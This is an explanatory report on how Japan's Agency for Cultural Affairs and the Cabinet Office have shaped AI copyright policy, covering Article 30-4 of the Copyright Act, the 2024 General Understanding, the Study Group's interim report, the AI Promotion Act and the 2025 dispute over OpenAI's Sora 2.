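# Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs and the Cabinet Office's intellectual property strategy on AI

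## Who makes AI copyright policy in Japan, and how two panels began in 2023

Two parts of the Japanese government shape how copyright law applies to artificial intelligence. The Agency for Cultural Affairs (Bunkachō), part of the education ministry, administers the Copyright Act and publishes the government's interpretation of it. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters (IP Headquarters), headed by the prime minister, sets policy for intellectual property as a whole, and a secretariat in the Cabinet Office does its day-to-day work. In 2023, as image generators and chatbots came into everyday use, the agency and the Cabinet Office each had a panel of outside experts examine the issue. The agency's panel dealt with copyright, while the Cabinet Office's panel, the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, covered all the main intellectual property laws, as well as technical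 safeguards and payment to creators.

### Who holds which power

Japan has no single ministry for intellectual property. The Agency for Cultural Affairs handles copyright, and the Patent Office, an arm of the economy ministry, handles patents, designs and trade marks. The economy ministry itself handles the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which covers trade secrets and close copies of a product's shape, as the Study Group (2024) set out in its interim report.

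The IP Headquarters administers none of these statutes. It works mainly through the yearly Intellectual Property Strategic Program, which assigns tasks to named ministries with a rough timetable, so it can refer a question to the agency without answering it. The arrangement predates generative AI. In March 2017 a committee under the IP Headquarters recommended considering the sharing of AI training data when designing new copyright exceptions. The Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Copyright Act the following year. The Cabinet Office secretariat's *Purpose and Background of the Study Group* (2023) treats the provision at the centre of today's dispute as the outcome of that recommendation.

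Only the Diet can change the Act, and only the courts can settle what it means in a particular case. The agency and the IP Headquarters mostly issue soft law, which is official guidance that creates expectations but no legal duty or penalty. The Cultural Council's *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* (2024), written by the agency's panel, opens with a notice that it is not binding and gives no final legal verdict on any existing AI system. The Study Group put a similar notice on its report. Disregarding such a document is not itself illegal, but it is risky because a judge may interpret the Act as the document does. Much of the guidance's practical influence comes from that possibility.

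### Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act

In *AI and Copyright*, a talk she gave to universities as head of the agency's copyright division, Keiko Momii (2023) explained that anyone who copies or transmits a work in Japan needs the owner's consent unless an exception in the Copyright Act applies. Training an AI model involves a great deal of copying. A developer gathers texts or pictures, stores them as a dataset and feeds them to a program that adjusts the model's numerical parameters. *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, by the Waseda University professor Tatsuhiro Ueno, points out that this copying could infringe the owner's right of reproduction even if it happens inside one company. Developers rely on the exception in Article 30-4, which has been in force since 1 January 2019.

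Its central condition is a non-enjoyment purpose, meaning that the user must not intend to enjoy, or let anyone else enjoy, the "thoughts or sentiments" expressed in the work (in the English translation Ueno quotes). Enjoyment here means roughly what a reader gets from a novel or a viewer from a film. A program that measures word patterns across a million novels gives nobody that experience, so on this reasoning the copying does not take what authors sell.

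The Article then lists cases that fit the condition. The one that matters for AI is data analysis, which means extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works. Any other use with a non-enjoyment purpose also qualifies. Lawyers disagree about whether every use for data analysis must count as non-enjoyment. Some hold that it must, because data analysis appears in the list. Others hold that a developer can analyse works while also intending the model to reproduce them for people to enjoy.

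The user may exploit the work in any way, but only to the extent necessary for the purpose. The proviso in the last sentence withdraws the exception where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", in light of the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The Act gives no threshold for unreasonable harm. The agency's usual example is a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A developer who copies it for training without paying takes a sale directly from the owner.

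The exception is broad by international standards. Japan adopted the world's first exception for data analysis in 2009 and rewrote it in the 2018 amendment. Ueno finds the current version more robust than those of other jurisdictions because it does not restrict who does the analysis or why, gives copyright owners no right to opt out and does not require developers to have had lawful access to the material. In the European Union, by contrast, owners can opt their works out of commercial data mining. Ueno has for years called Japan a "paradise for machine learning", though he insists that the phrase applies only to training and does not excuse infringement in a model's output.

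Generative AI strained this settlement. In August 2022 the British company Stability AI released the code and trained model of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for free. Other developers soon trained versions further on a single artist's pictures so that the output imitated that artist's style. Copyright protects concrete expression, not ideas or style. A developer could therefore copy an artist's work without permission under Article 30-4, and the resulting model could generate pictures that competed with hers without taking anything the law protects.

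The office of Taro Yamada, a member of the Diet, collected complaints of this kind in March 2023. Its *AI Image Generation and Its Challenges* (2023) includes one illustrator's objection that a user can feed in other people's images and post a finished picture within seconds, greatly harming creators. Another objects that the people whose work trained the model receive no money, and a third calls the Act, as in force since January 2019, inadequate and ambiguous. Because a politician's office selected these messages, they cannot show how many artists felt this way, but they do show what the complaint was. The drafters had written an exception for copying that does not substitute for the original, and generators trained under it were producing work for the same market. Whether the Article covered this situation depended on its two least settled parts, the non-enjoyment purpose and the proviso.

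### From the May papers to the agency's subcommittee

The government first responded by explaining existing law. On 15 May 2023 the agency presented its basic position to the AI Strategy Team (2023), a cross-ministry group of officials led by Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister. The agency's resulting one-page paper, *On the Relationship between AI and Copyright*, distinguishes development and training, where the question is whether Article 30-4 applies, from the generation and use of output, where the ordinary test of infringement applies. Under that test, the new work must be similar to the older one in its creative expression, and its maker must have relied on the older one. A copyright owner who proves both can seek damages and an injunction, and the infringer may face criminal penalties.

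The paper also gives an early example of a purpose that fails the non-enjoyment test. If someone extracts information from landscape photographs to make computer-generated video, and wants viewers to sense the photographs' essential expressive features in it, that person has an enjoyment purpose as well as an analytical one, so Article 30-4 does not cover the copying.

The page ends with two telephone numbers, one at the agency for copyright questions and one at the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat for questions about the content industry. That secretariat is separate from the office that serves the IP Headquarters. The agency promised to hold seminars on the existing rules and to review the open issues quickly with legal scholars and practising lawyers.

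On 26 May the AI Strategy Council, a group of eight outside experts, published its *Tentative Summary of Issues on AI* (2023), which covers the whole of AI policy. The summary lists copyright infringement sixth among seven risks, after others such as leaks of confidential information, disinformation and cyberattacks. The council feared infringement on such a scale that individual owners could not pursue their cases, but it also noted that generative AI was making video production more efficient. It wanted the government first to explain existing copyright law carefully and then to work out the unclear points with experts. On regulation in general, it warned against treating hard law and soft law as an either-or choice. It preferred to start from existing statutes and guidelines and to consider more only where those fell short.

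The IP Headquarters turned this into an assignment two weeks later. In the IP Headquarters' *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2023* (2023), dated 9 June, generative AI is one of ten priorities. The programme sets out three copyright questions:

- how much a person must contribute creatively before AI output counts as a work;
- when the use of output that resembles a training work infringes copyright;
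- what counts as unreasonable harm under the proviso of Article 30-4.

The Cabinet Office and the education ministry jointly received the copyright questions as a task for the short and medium term. The Cabinet Office and the economy ministry received a parallel task on patent examination and inventions that an AI system might make by itself. The copyright assignment was to analyse concrete cases, clarify the law and consider "necessary measures". That wording allowed for legislation but didn't promise it, and it gave little reason to expect a quick amendment of Article 30-4.

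The agency began its part of the work on 26 July, when the Legal Subcommittee of its advisory body, the Cultural Council, held the first of seven meetings on AI. The subcommittee was to explain how the existing Act applied to AI. The agency did not want to wait for court precedents to accumulate, according to *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* by the Japan Copyright Office (the English name of the agency's copyright division).

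### The Study Group

The Cabinet Office secretariat had been planning a second panel alongside the agency's work. Its outline from before the launch, *On Convening the Study Group (Provisional Name)*, proposed about ten members, a start in September and, if possible, a summary of issues by the end of the year. The panel would build on the agency's legal analysis and on research by the Patent Office. The outline then lists joint guidelines with the agency and other ministries, with a question mark after them.

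The Study Group first met on 4 October. Mr Nasuno, the head of the secretariat, explained in his opening remarks why the panel was needed, according to its minutes (Study Group, 2023). He said that AI models were beginning to handle text, images and video together, so rights other than copyright needed attention. He also said that legal analysis would not be enough, and that the panel should look at technical measures and ways of returning revenue to creators, because he doubted that creative work could sustain itself without them. He added that inventions made with AI needed study as well.

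Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired the 13-member panel of law professors, practising lawyers, AI researchers and people from AI and content businesses. Three members also sat on the AI Strategy Council: the AI governance researcher Arisa Ema, the lawyer Atsushi Okada, and Yohei Sadoshima, president of the creators' agency Cork. No association of artists, authors or performers had a seat, but such bodies could speak as witnesses. The panel heard from the music copyright society JASRAC, the newspaper publishers' association, Microsoft Japan and the game company Level-5. Observers attended from the agency, the Patent Office, the competition authority and the ministries of economy, justice, communications and foreign affairs.

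The secretariat invited public comments from 5 October to 5 November and received 1,133 submissions. Industry defended the existing exception. In its *Opinion on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era* (2023), the electronics association JEITA saw no need to amend Article 30-4 and asked the panel to remember fields, such as manufacturing and logistics, where creators' worries hardly arise. BSA (2023), which represents software companies, wanted copyright law to keep encouraging AI development. Other respondents asked for clearer limits on the Article, or doubted that an artist could ever prove that a model had relied on her work. The Study Group added the protection of labour, style and voices to its agenda because respondents had raised these issues.

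Most members who spoke on Article 30-4 at the first meeting wanted to keep it. Naoaki Okazaki, who researches language models, called it very important for developers. The law professor Yoshiyuki Tamura thought it was splendid and wanted its core left alone, though he also argued that the law should intervene where technical barriers to data collection fail. Several members disliked a draft principle about "balance" between AI progress and the protection of rights, because it made the two sound opposed. The secretariat dropped the word before the interim report.

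Atsushi Okada said that no matter how precisely the experts interpreted the Act, their work could have little practical effect unless AI companies were reasonably transparent and accountable about what they did. A copyright owner who cannot find out whether a developer copied her work has little use for a precise rule on when such copying is lawful.

Okada also worried that both panels could miss some questions. The secretariat had left the interpretation of the Copyright Act to the agency's subcommittee. The Study Group was to cover designs, trade marks, unfair competition and patents, and to ask what technology and contracts could do where legal rules were not enough. Okada did not want it simply to hand copyright over, and he asked for constant exchange between the two panels. Some exchange followed through Ueno, who sat on both, and on 11 December the agency brought its subcommittee's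 open questions to the Study Group. Two of those questions, in the agency's *On the State of Discussion in the Legal Subcommittee* (2023), were whether the proviso applies to a developer who trains on pirated copies, and whether it applies to one who gets round a technical block on copying. The Study Group left the answers to the subcommittee and quoted the subcommittee's text in the copyright chapter of its interim report.

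## The copyright guidance, the interim report and the Strategic Program of 2024

In March 2024, the agency's subcommittee published its interpretation of the Copyright Act. The Study Group based its May interim report on that interpretation, and the IP Headquarters included the combined approach in the Strategic Program in June.

The subcommittee released a draft on 23 January and received 24,938 comments by 12 February, 73 of them from organisations, according to Ueno. The National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024) reported that members made further changes on 29 February. Even at the last meeting, the agency's officials suggested keeping the word "draft" in the title because the document's views were provisional. The General Understanding appeared on 15 March, and six days later the agency reported on its work to the Study Group, according to the panel's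 minutes.

The General Understanding addresses the concerns of creators, developers and users. Creators objected to training without permission, the use of pirated copies and the loss of work to models that imitate their style. Developers feared liability for unintended infringement. Users feared infringing by accident, and some also feared public attacks for using AI lawfully. The subcommittee could offer them only an interpretation of the law, because copyright law governs relations between private parties and the agency cannot set a binding standard as a regulator might.

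### Copying for training

Article 30-4 covers only copying with a non-enjoyment purpose. The subcommittee held that a developer loses the exception if even one of several purposes is enjoyment. This matters most in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A developer who fine-tunes a model to output protected expression from the training works needs permission. The same reasoning applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database and passes what it finds to the model, which composes an answer. Building that database involves copying, and the exception does not apply if the aim is to output protected expression from the works in it. Article 47-5 may still allow short extracts that are incidental to a search or analysis service.

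The test concerns the works the developer copies. A footnote in the General Understanding explains that a developer does not lose the exception by looking forward to enjoying the new pictures a model will make.

Outsiders will often find a developer's purpose hard to prove. In the subcommittee's view, a model's output of protected expression does not ordinarily show that its developer had an enjoyment purpose during training, but it may be one factor pointing that way if it happens "remarkably frequently". An earlier draft lacked the word "remarkably", and Ueno pressed for a change, warning that companies might think they had to prevent every frequent overlap to keep the exception.

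The members disagreed more sharply about models trained on a single artist's work. A small set of pictures by one artist may share protected expression as well as unprotected style, and a developer who intends to reproduce that expression needs permission. A model that copies only the style, but whose output draws customers away from the artist, is a harder case. The prevailing view was that this does not cause "unreasonable" harm under the proviso. Some members disagreed, and the subcommittee recorded their opinion in the main text, the only dissent it included there.

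Ueno defends the prevailing view on three grounds. First, sales lost to imitation of style do not harm an interest that copyright protects. Second, Article 30-4 plainly allows a programmer to study a rival's software, even though reusing its unprotected algorithms may also reduce the rival's sales. Third, a wider proviso might deter companies from building specialised models. This view keeps copyright within its usual limits but leaves the illustrators who complained in 2023 without a copyright remedy for the competition they feared most.

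Copyright owners have a stronger case when they sell data for analysis. The subcommittee gave the example of a website that shows articles to readers and also sells organised data through a paid interface. A developer who avoids the fee by copying the articles from the public pages may fall under the proviso. The subcommittee extended this reasoning to databases that are not yet on sale. A developer may need permission if it gets round a site's block on AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) and collects the material in bulk, when facts such as the site's past licensing suggest that it will sell a training database. The subcommittee wanted AI companies to disclose their crawlers' names, and rights holders to announce the databases they sell or plan to sell, so that such situations would be easier to recognise.

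The subcommittee wanted developers to strictly avoid knowingly collecting training data from pirate sites, but it tied the legal risk to a model's output, which is weaker than banning the copying itself. According to the passage that the Study Group quotes in its interim report, a company that knowingly uses such a site is more likely to bear responsibility if its model later produces infringing material.

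Japanese law may not apply to foreign developers. The General Understanding treats running a data-collection program on a server in Japan as one factor in favour of applying it, and offering a service that sends infringing output to users in Japan as another.

### Outputs, liability and authorship

The subcommittee kept the ordinary test of similarity and reliance for the output stage. A user who enters an existing picture, or the title of a work, and obtains something similar has relied on that work. If the user had never seen the work but the model was trained on it, a court would normally presume reliance. The user can rebut the presumption by showing that technical safeguards keep the model from outputting expression from the works it was trained on. Ueno thinks the conditions for this rebuttal need further study.

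Users who infringe unknowingly therefore face some risk. A copyright owner can obtain an injunction against them, but damages require intent or negligence, and criminal punishment requires intent.

The person who generates infringing output is normally liable for it. A developer or service provider may also be liable if its model often produces infringing material, or if it knew that this was likely and did nothing to prevent it. Filters and similar precautions reduce its risk of liability, even when a user deliberately asks for a copy.

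AI output counts as a work with its own copyright only if a person contributed creatively. Detailed instructions count toward this if they describe creative expression, but not if they convey only ideas, however long they are. The number of attempts is irrelevant by itself, but a user who repeatedly inspects the result and revises the instructions may have contributed creatively. Merely choosing among outputs is not enough. If someone retouches an image creatively, copyright normally covers the retouched parts and does not change the status of the rest.

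### What the interim report added

The Study Group published its interim report on 28 May. The report's copyright chapter quotes the General Understanding without offering a different interpretation, and is no more binding than that document. The panel's own contributions concern the other intellectual property laws, technology and payment.

Training on registered designs or trade marks does not normally infringe them, because the developer is not making the designed product or using the mark to sell goods. Output is riskier than under copyright law, since infringement of a design or trade mark does not require reliance, so a company can infringe a registered design that it has never seen and that was not in its model's training data. For trade secrets, feeding a wrongfully obtained secret into a training program may itself be unlawful use. For patents, the panel kept the rule that an inventor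 must be a human who contributed creatively to the distinctive part of the invention.

The panel considered whether general tort law could protect style, but tort law offered little protection either. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court had found a company liable for systematically copying newspaper headlines, reasoning that the effort behind them deserved protection. In 2011, however, the Supreme Court held that using a work outside the Copyright Act's protection is not a tort unless the use harms a separate legal interest. The panel therefore pointed creators towards contracts and technical barriers.

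Voices are more likely to be protected, at least those of well-known performers. The Supreme Court has recognised a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial appeal of their name and likeness. According to an official commentary on the judgment, this right also covers the voice. A voice actor could invoke it against someone who sells an imitation of her voice as a product or uses it in advertising, if the purpose is solely to exploit its appeal. The right does not give her general control over AI training. The Copyright Act protects her recorded performances, but Article 30-4 applies to those too.

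The panel found limits in every technical measure it examined:

- A robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone, but some crawlers ignore it, and it offers no protection once someone reposts a picture elsewhere.
- Passwords have stronger legal backing, since getting round them may be a crime under the law on unauthorised computer access.
- Tools such as Glaze, from the University of Chicago, add noise to an image so that a model misreads the artist's style. Using such tools maliciously to disrupt an AI company's business could be a crime.
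- Watermarks can identify AI output, but people can remove them.

Some respondents wanted a right to have works removed from trained models. The panel replied that removal generally meant retraining the model without those works, and it left open whether companies should bear that burden.

The panel also rejected a uniform statutory payment for training. Article 30-4 rests on the premise that the uses it covers do not normally harm copyright owners, so the panel saw no clear theoretical basis for charging for them. Identifying every owner would also be impractical. The panel preferred voluntary contracts and cited the photo agency Amana Images, which planned an image generator that could identify the 100 to 300 training pictures that contributed most to each output. The agency would share its revenue with the photographers. For creators, the weakness of this approach is that payment depends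 on a company choosing to pay.

The panel argued chiefly that law, technology and contracts must work together. The law establishes when a developer needs permission, technical barriers help owners control access, and contracts provide payment. The panel then drew on the AI Guidelines for Business and the Hiroshima code of conduct to list what it expected of each group.

| Group | Main actions in the interim report |
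|---|---|
| Developers | Obey the law and password restrictions; respect robots.txt; license training data where possible; prevent models from outputting training data; keep data traceable; explain how they collect it |
| Providers | Add safeguards against copying; plan for infringements; tell users about risks and training data; write suitable terms of service |
| Business users | Check a service's terms, data and filters; keep trade secrets out of it; take responsibility for using its output; publish a policy on AI use |
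| Private users | Check a service's terms and filters; understand that output may contain errors; keep output to personal or household use |
| Rights holders | Learn the rules and use advice services; prepare and license datasets, or restrict access through terms of use, robots.txt, passwords or image noise |

The only actions listed as legal requirements are obeying the law and respecting password restrictions. The panel warned that taking the other actions would not lead to a finding of legality or confer any other legal status. Whether a developer respects robots.txt does not by itself determine whether they infringe copyright.

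### An illustrators' dataset under both texts

Suppose an illustration site uses robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers and is preparing a labelled dataset of its members' pictures to sell for training. A developer building a general image model collects a few scattered pictures from the site. Article 30-4 would ordinarily permit this copying, even if the crawler ignored robots.txt, because copying a few pictures does not reproduce the dataset.

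A developer who ignores robots.txt and copies most of the collection is in a weaker position. If the site has licensed similar datasets before, or has announced this one, others can infer that it plans to sell the data. The proviso may then apply, in which case the developer would need permission. The case for applying the proviso is weaker if robots.txt is the only evidence, since the subcommittee paired such measures with other facts, like past licensing.

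Even then, according to Ueno, the claim holds only if the dataset is itself a copyrighted database, with creativity in how its makers selected or arranged the material, and the developer's copy reproduces that creativity. A site that includes everything its members upload might fail this test. The permission also concerns the database copyright, not the copyright in each picture. If the site owns the database, an illustrator will share in the money only if her agreement with the site provides for it.

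The interim report states more flatly that training requires permission once a rights holder offers a paid database. The General Understanding does not go so far, so a site relying on the report's wording could overestimate its rights. An illustrator has a more direct claim if a developer fine-tunes a model on her pictures to reproduce their creative expression, because the developer then needs her permission whether or not a dataset exists.

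Even where the developer needs no permission, a contract can benefit both sides. The developer might pay for high-quality files with reliable labels, and the site could negotiate limits on how customers use the output. The Study Group saw no legal obstacle to such agreements, though the developer is free to refuse and rely on the exception.

The site might instead ban AI training in its terms of use. This raises what lawyers call the "override problem", which Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* describes as whether such terms can restrict acts that copyright law allows. The Study Group noted that opinions differ on whether parties can contract out of the Act's exceptions. It nevertheless advised rights holders who oppose training to consider platforms whose terms ban it.

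### The Strategic Program and the follow-up

The IP Headquarters adopted the Strategic Program 2024 on 4 June, a week after the interim report, and kept the report's combination of law, technology and contract. The agency's role was mainly to explain existing law. In its interim report, the Study Group had described this work as making the General Understanding accessible to the public and running a network of interested parties, which the agency had set up so that rights holders and AI companies could communicate.

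On 31 July the agency's copyright division issued its *Checklist and Guidance on AI and Copyright* (2024). It turns the General Understanding into advice for developers, providers, users and rights holders, using a structure taken from the Study Group's list. Someone who follows every item could still be liable, and missing an item does not automatically create liability.

In a lawsuit, a developer who relies on Article 30-4 must generally prove that its conditions are met, which gives developers a practical reason to follow the agency's advice to keep records of data sources and training decisions. A rights holder does not have to prove that her work was in the training data. She can point to the user's prompts, the fame of her work or a very close resemblance, and can ask a court to order disclosure of documents. The agency also urges developers to tell users where their data came from,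 as far as technology and trade secrets allow. This partly answers Atsushi Okada's call for transparency at the Study Group's first meeting, but disclosure remains voluntary outside a lawsuit.

The checklist also addresses the destruction of a model, a remedy that worries AI companies. Infringement during training does not ordinarily justify destroying the model, but a court might order it if the model is so likely to reproduce the works it was trained on that it counts as a copy of them.

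Ueno objects to the advice on datasets in the checklist, which simplifies the guidance for creators. The agency tells rights holders that they can legally prevent unauthorised training by ensuring that a collection containing their works is on sale as a training database. He thinks this could mislead them, because the General Understanding recognises a claim over the database but not over the individual works in it.

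The Cabinet Office secretariat followed on 15 November with a guide to the interim report for rights holders.

### Whether the guidance narrows Article 30-4

Much of the AI industry welcomed the draft. JANE (2024), a business association, rated it highly and reported that many AI developers already respected robots.txt. The electronics association JEITA also welcomed it, but wanted the title to make clear that the draft dealt mainly with generative AI. The title did not change, although the General Understanding cautions against unintended effects on other technologies that depend on Article 30-4.

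A comment published on a Meiji University website in February 2024 argued that the subcommittee had gone too far, and that courts should interpret such a flexible provision when real disputes arise. It criticised the draft for taking positions on hypothetical cases, especially for inferring a future database sale from a technical barrier, and called for a clear statement that the text was not an officially approved interpretation. The notice on the final version presents the text only as the subcommittee's views at the time of publication.

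Scholars disagree about both halves of the Article. Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe have argued that data analysis always counts as a non-enjoyment purpose, which would rule out the subcommittee's treatment of fine-tuning. But Echi would read the proviso more broadly and might apply it to models trained on one creator's works. Ueno accepts the subcommittee's view of mixed purposes but wants the proviso read narrowly. Before the 2018 amendment, the exception for data analysis excluded only databases made for that purpose, and a Diet committee resolved that uses covered by the old exceptions should remain covered. The General Understanding does not resolve this dispute.

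According to SOFTIC, a software information foundation, the agency answered that the document refined the interpretation of existing law. This is convincing on mixed purposes, since the agency had already given an example in May 2023, but less so on databases not yet for sale, because its earlier example concerned databases already on the market. Even so, the guidance did not create a general right to refuse training. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) still describes an exception without an opt-out.

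## General AI governance from the Hiroshima AI Process to the AI Promotion Act, 2023 to 2025

While the two panels studied copyright, other parts of the Japanese government worked on general AI governance. They started with voluntary international principles in 2023, turned these into guidance for Japanese businesses in 2024, and took a bill through the Diet in 2025. These texts all mention intellectual property, usually in a line or two, but none of them changes what the Copyright Act allows.

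### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. On 20 May, at the summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders instructed their ministers to hold talks on generative AI, together with the OECD, before the end of the year. The mandate, which the Study Group reproduced in its interim report, suggests topics such as governance, transparency, disinformation and the protection of intellectual property, including copyright.

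G7 ministers met on 7 September, and on 30 October the leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. On 1 December the ministers combined these with principles for everyone involved in AI and plans for joint research to form the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the leaders welcomed on 6 December. Hiroki Habuka and David U. Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first AI policy package that the G7's leaders had agreed.

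The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions. Most concern safety testing, security and public reporting. The eleventh encourages organisations to adopt safeguards "to respect rights related to privacy and intellectual property, including copyright-protected content".

This wording assumes that the rights exist but does not define their extent. Whether copying a novel to train a model is an infringement still depends on national law, which differed widely across the G7. Japan's exception had no opt-out, the EU's had one, and American courts applied fair use, which depends on the facts of each case. The G7 could hardly have written a common rule without asking some members to change their statutes. Organisations following the code are instead expected to comply with "applicable legal frameworks", and each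 jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way. A company that trains on pictures whose owner has opted out could therefore comply with the code in Japan but breach it in France.

The code also does little to help artists find out whether a company used their work. It recommends that developers keep datasets traceable and publish a report on each significant new release. But its examples of what to report are safety evaluations, capabilities, limitations and effects on society, and do not include the sources of training data.

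The G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring compliance with the code, and organisations now voluntarily publish reports on their compliance through the OECD. The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. The 17 participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies such as NTT and SoftBank, and one preparatory school.

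### The AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which incorporate the Hiroshima principles into domestic guidance. The guidelines define three business roles. Developers build and train AI systems, providers offer them as products or services, and business users employ them in their own work. One company may have several roles. A publisher that uses an image generator for its book covers is a business user, but it becomes a provider if it builds the generator into an app for its readers. The guidelines do not cover rights holders or people who use AI privately, so the Study Group had to add both to its own list of recommended actions.

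Ten principles apply to all three roles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. Intellectual property is not among them and comes up mainly in the advice on training data, where the ministries ask developers to handle other people's protected material lawfully. As with the Hiroshima code, the reader has to consult the Copyright Act, and so the agency's interpretation of it, to learn what that requires.

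The ministries can revise the guidelines without a vote in the Diet. The current version, 1.2, was published on 31 March 2026, according to *Japan's AI Legislation*, a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026).

### From guidance to a statute

For a time the government seemed likely to go further. In early 2024 it signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That May the cross-ministry AI Strategy Team produced a paper on AI regulation that discussed when binding law should apply and addressed the risk of intellectual property infringement under a separate heading.

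The AI Strategy Council then had a study group look into legislation. According to the council's summary of its interim report, the group met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses. It recommended a light statute that would let the state investigate serious problems and seek information from companies in Japan and abroad, but would limit binding regulation to matters that companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily. Jiji Press's *Japan Panel Seeks Law to Gain Cooperation from AI Developers* (2024) reported that the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, ordered a bill on 26 December, the day the council adopted these recommendations.

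The upper house passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the provisions on the new headquarters and the basic plan followed on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's reasons for the law were that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens were uneasy about the technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the act an "innovation-first" blueprint.

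### What the Act provides

The Act has 28 articles, and most of them set out the government's duties. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, the cabinet adopts it, and the headquarters coordinates the ministries that carry it out. The government must also issue guidelines in line with international norms, and the headquarters adopted a set on 19 December 2025.

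Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act is the main provision for companies. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in business. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), these businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and ordinary citizens need only endeavour to do so. The Act contains no fines or other penalties, even for businesses that do not cooperate.

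Article 16 comes closest to a supervisory power. The government is to collect information about AI and analyse cases in which someone infringed people's rights by using it for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods. Based on its findings, it may give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". No provision lets officials order a company to hand over documents or change a service.

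The Act mentions copyright once, in Article 3, which lists copyright infringement, along with crime and leaks of personal information, as a harm that improper development or use of AI might cause, and therefore calls for the process to be transparent. This is a principle for government policy and does not entitle an illustrator to ask a developer what it trained on. Chambers' guide to AI and intellectual property accordingly describes the Act as having no rules on the subject. Article 12 slightly favors access to data over copyright protection, because it directs the government to make datasets widely available to researchers and businesses and does not mention the consent of those whose works they contain.

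The first basic plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, has more to offer creators. The IP Headquarters (2026) summarised its commitments in the *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026*:

- transparency that supports both the protection and the use of intellectual property;
- payment to the holders of content;
- an advice service for people whose rights generative AI may have infringed;
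- plain information about AI and intellectual property.

These are tasks for ministries, and the commitment on payment does not require developers to pay anyone. The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026 and promised in it to keep the whole system, including the Act, under "active and constant" review.

The Act does not mention the IP Headquarters or set out how it should work with the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister heads both, and in autumn 2025 one minister, Minoru Kiuchi, held the portfolios for both AI strategy and intellectual property strategy. In practice the AI Strategic Headquarters sets general aims, such as transparency, and the IP Headquarters works out what they mean for intellectual property. For example, the IP Headquarters' secretariat relied on the Act's principles and the basic plan when it prepared the Principles Code of 2026. The AI Strategic Headquarters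 may also ask any ministry, including the agency's parent ministry, for documents and explanations. Neither headquarters gained authority over the interpretation of Article 30-4.

### The dispute over Sora 2

OpenAI's release of Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, four weeks after the Act came fully into force, was an early test of the new arrangements. The model turns written instructions into short videos with sound. Comics Beat reported that users were soon posting clips of characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball and Mario. Copyright owners had a stronger complaint than the illustrators of 2023, because the clips showed recognisable characters rather than just imitating a style.

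The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on Monday 6 October to take measures against infringement, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The secretariat that serves the IP Headquarters, not the agency, sent the request online. Kiuchi made it public that Friday. He called anime and manga irreplaceable treasures and said the government had asked the company "not to engage in any actions that could constitute copyright infringement". The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, more specifically asked OpenAI for a system of prior consent, according to a Nikkei report listed in the OECD's *Japanese Government Requests OpenAI to Prevent Copyright Infringement by Sora 2 AI* (2025).

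Ministers relied on persuasion. Kiuchi described the contact as a request, but Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and ruling-party lawmaker, brought up the Act. According to The Decoder, he warned of "serious legal and political problems" and suggested that the government could use Article 16 if the violations continued. Article 16 would have let the government investigate and advise the company, which was close to what the government was already doing.

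The German technology site heise argued in *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* that Japan had no legal basis for its demand. This is fair in that ministers could not compel OpenAI to comply, but a request that the company is free to refuse needs no legal basis. The characters' owners were better placed because they could sue over infringing clips under the Copyright Act, and the General Understanding's views on foreign services and providers' liability favoured them.

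OpenAI responded with plans for an opt-out system for rights holders, more transparency about training data and stronger filters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2*. An opt-out would fall short of what Taira wanted, because each rights holder would have to discover the problem and object. How much the Japanese government contributed is unclear, since OpenAI had faced a backlash since shortly after the release and might have made similar plans anyway.

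### Speed and leverage

The dispute shows why officials like soft law. The Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI six days after Sora 2's release, long before any court could have ruled. The G7 took only about five months to go from mandate to published code. Guidance is also easy to revise, which matters because the products change so fast. A legislator drafting detailed duties in 2023 could not have known about Sora 2. A heavier law might also discourage businesses that are already slow to take up AI. In a survey cited in the Strategic Program 2026, 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, compared with more than 90% in the United States, Germany and China.

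Supporters add that existing law, including the ordinary test of infringement, still applies alongside the Act. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to assume that no action is needed just because the Act has no penalties, since the official guidelines fill in what it leaves out.

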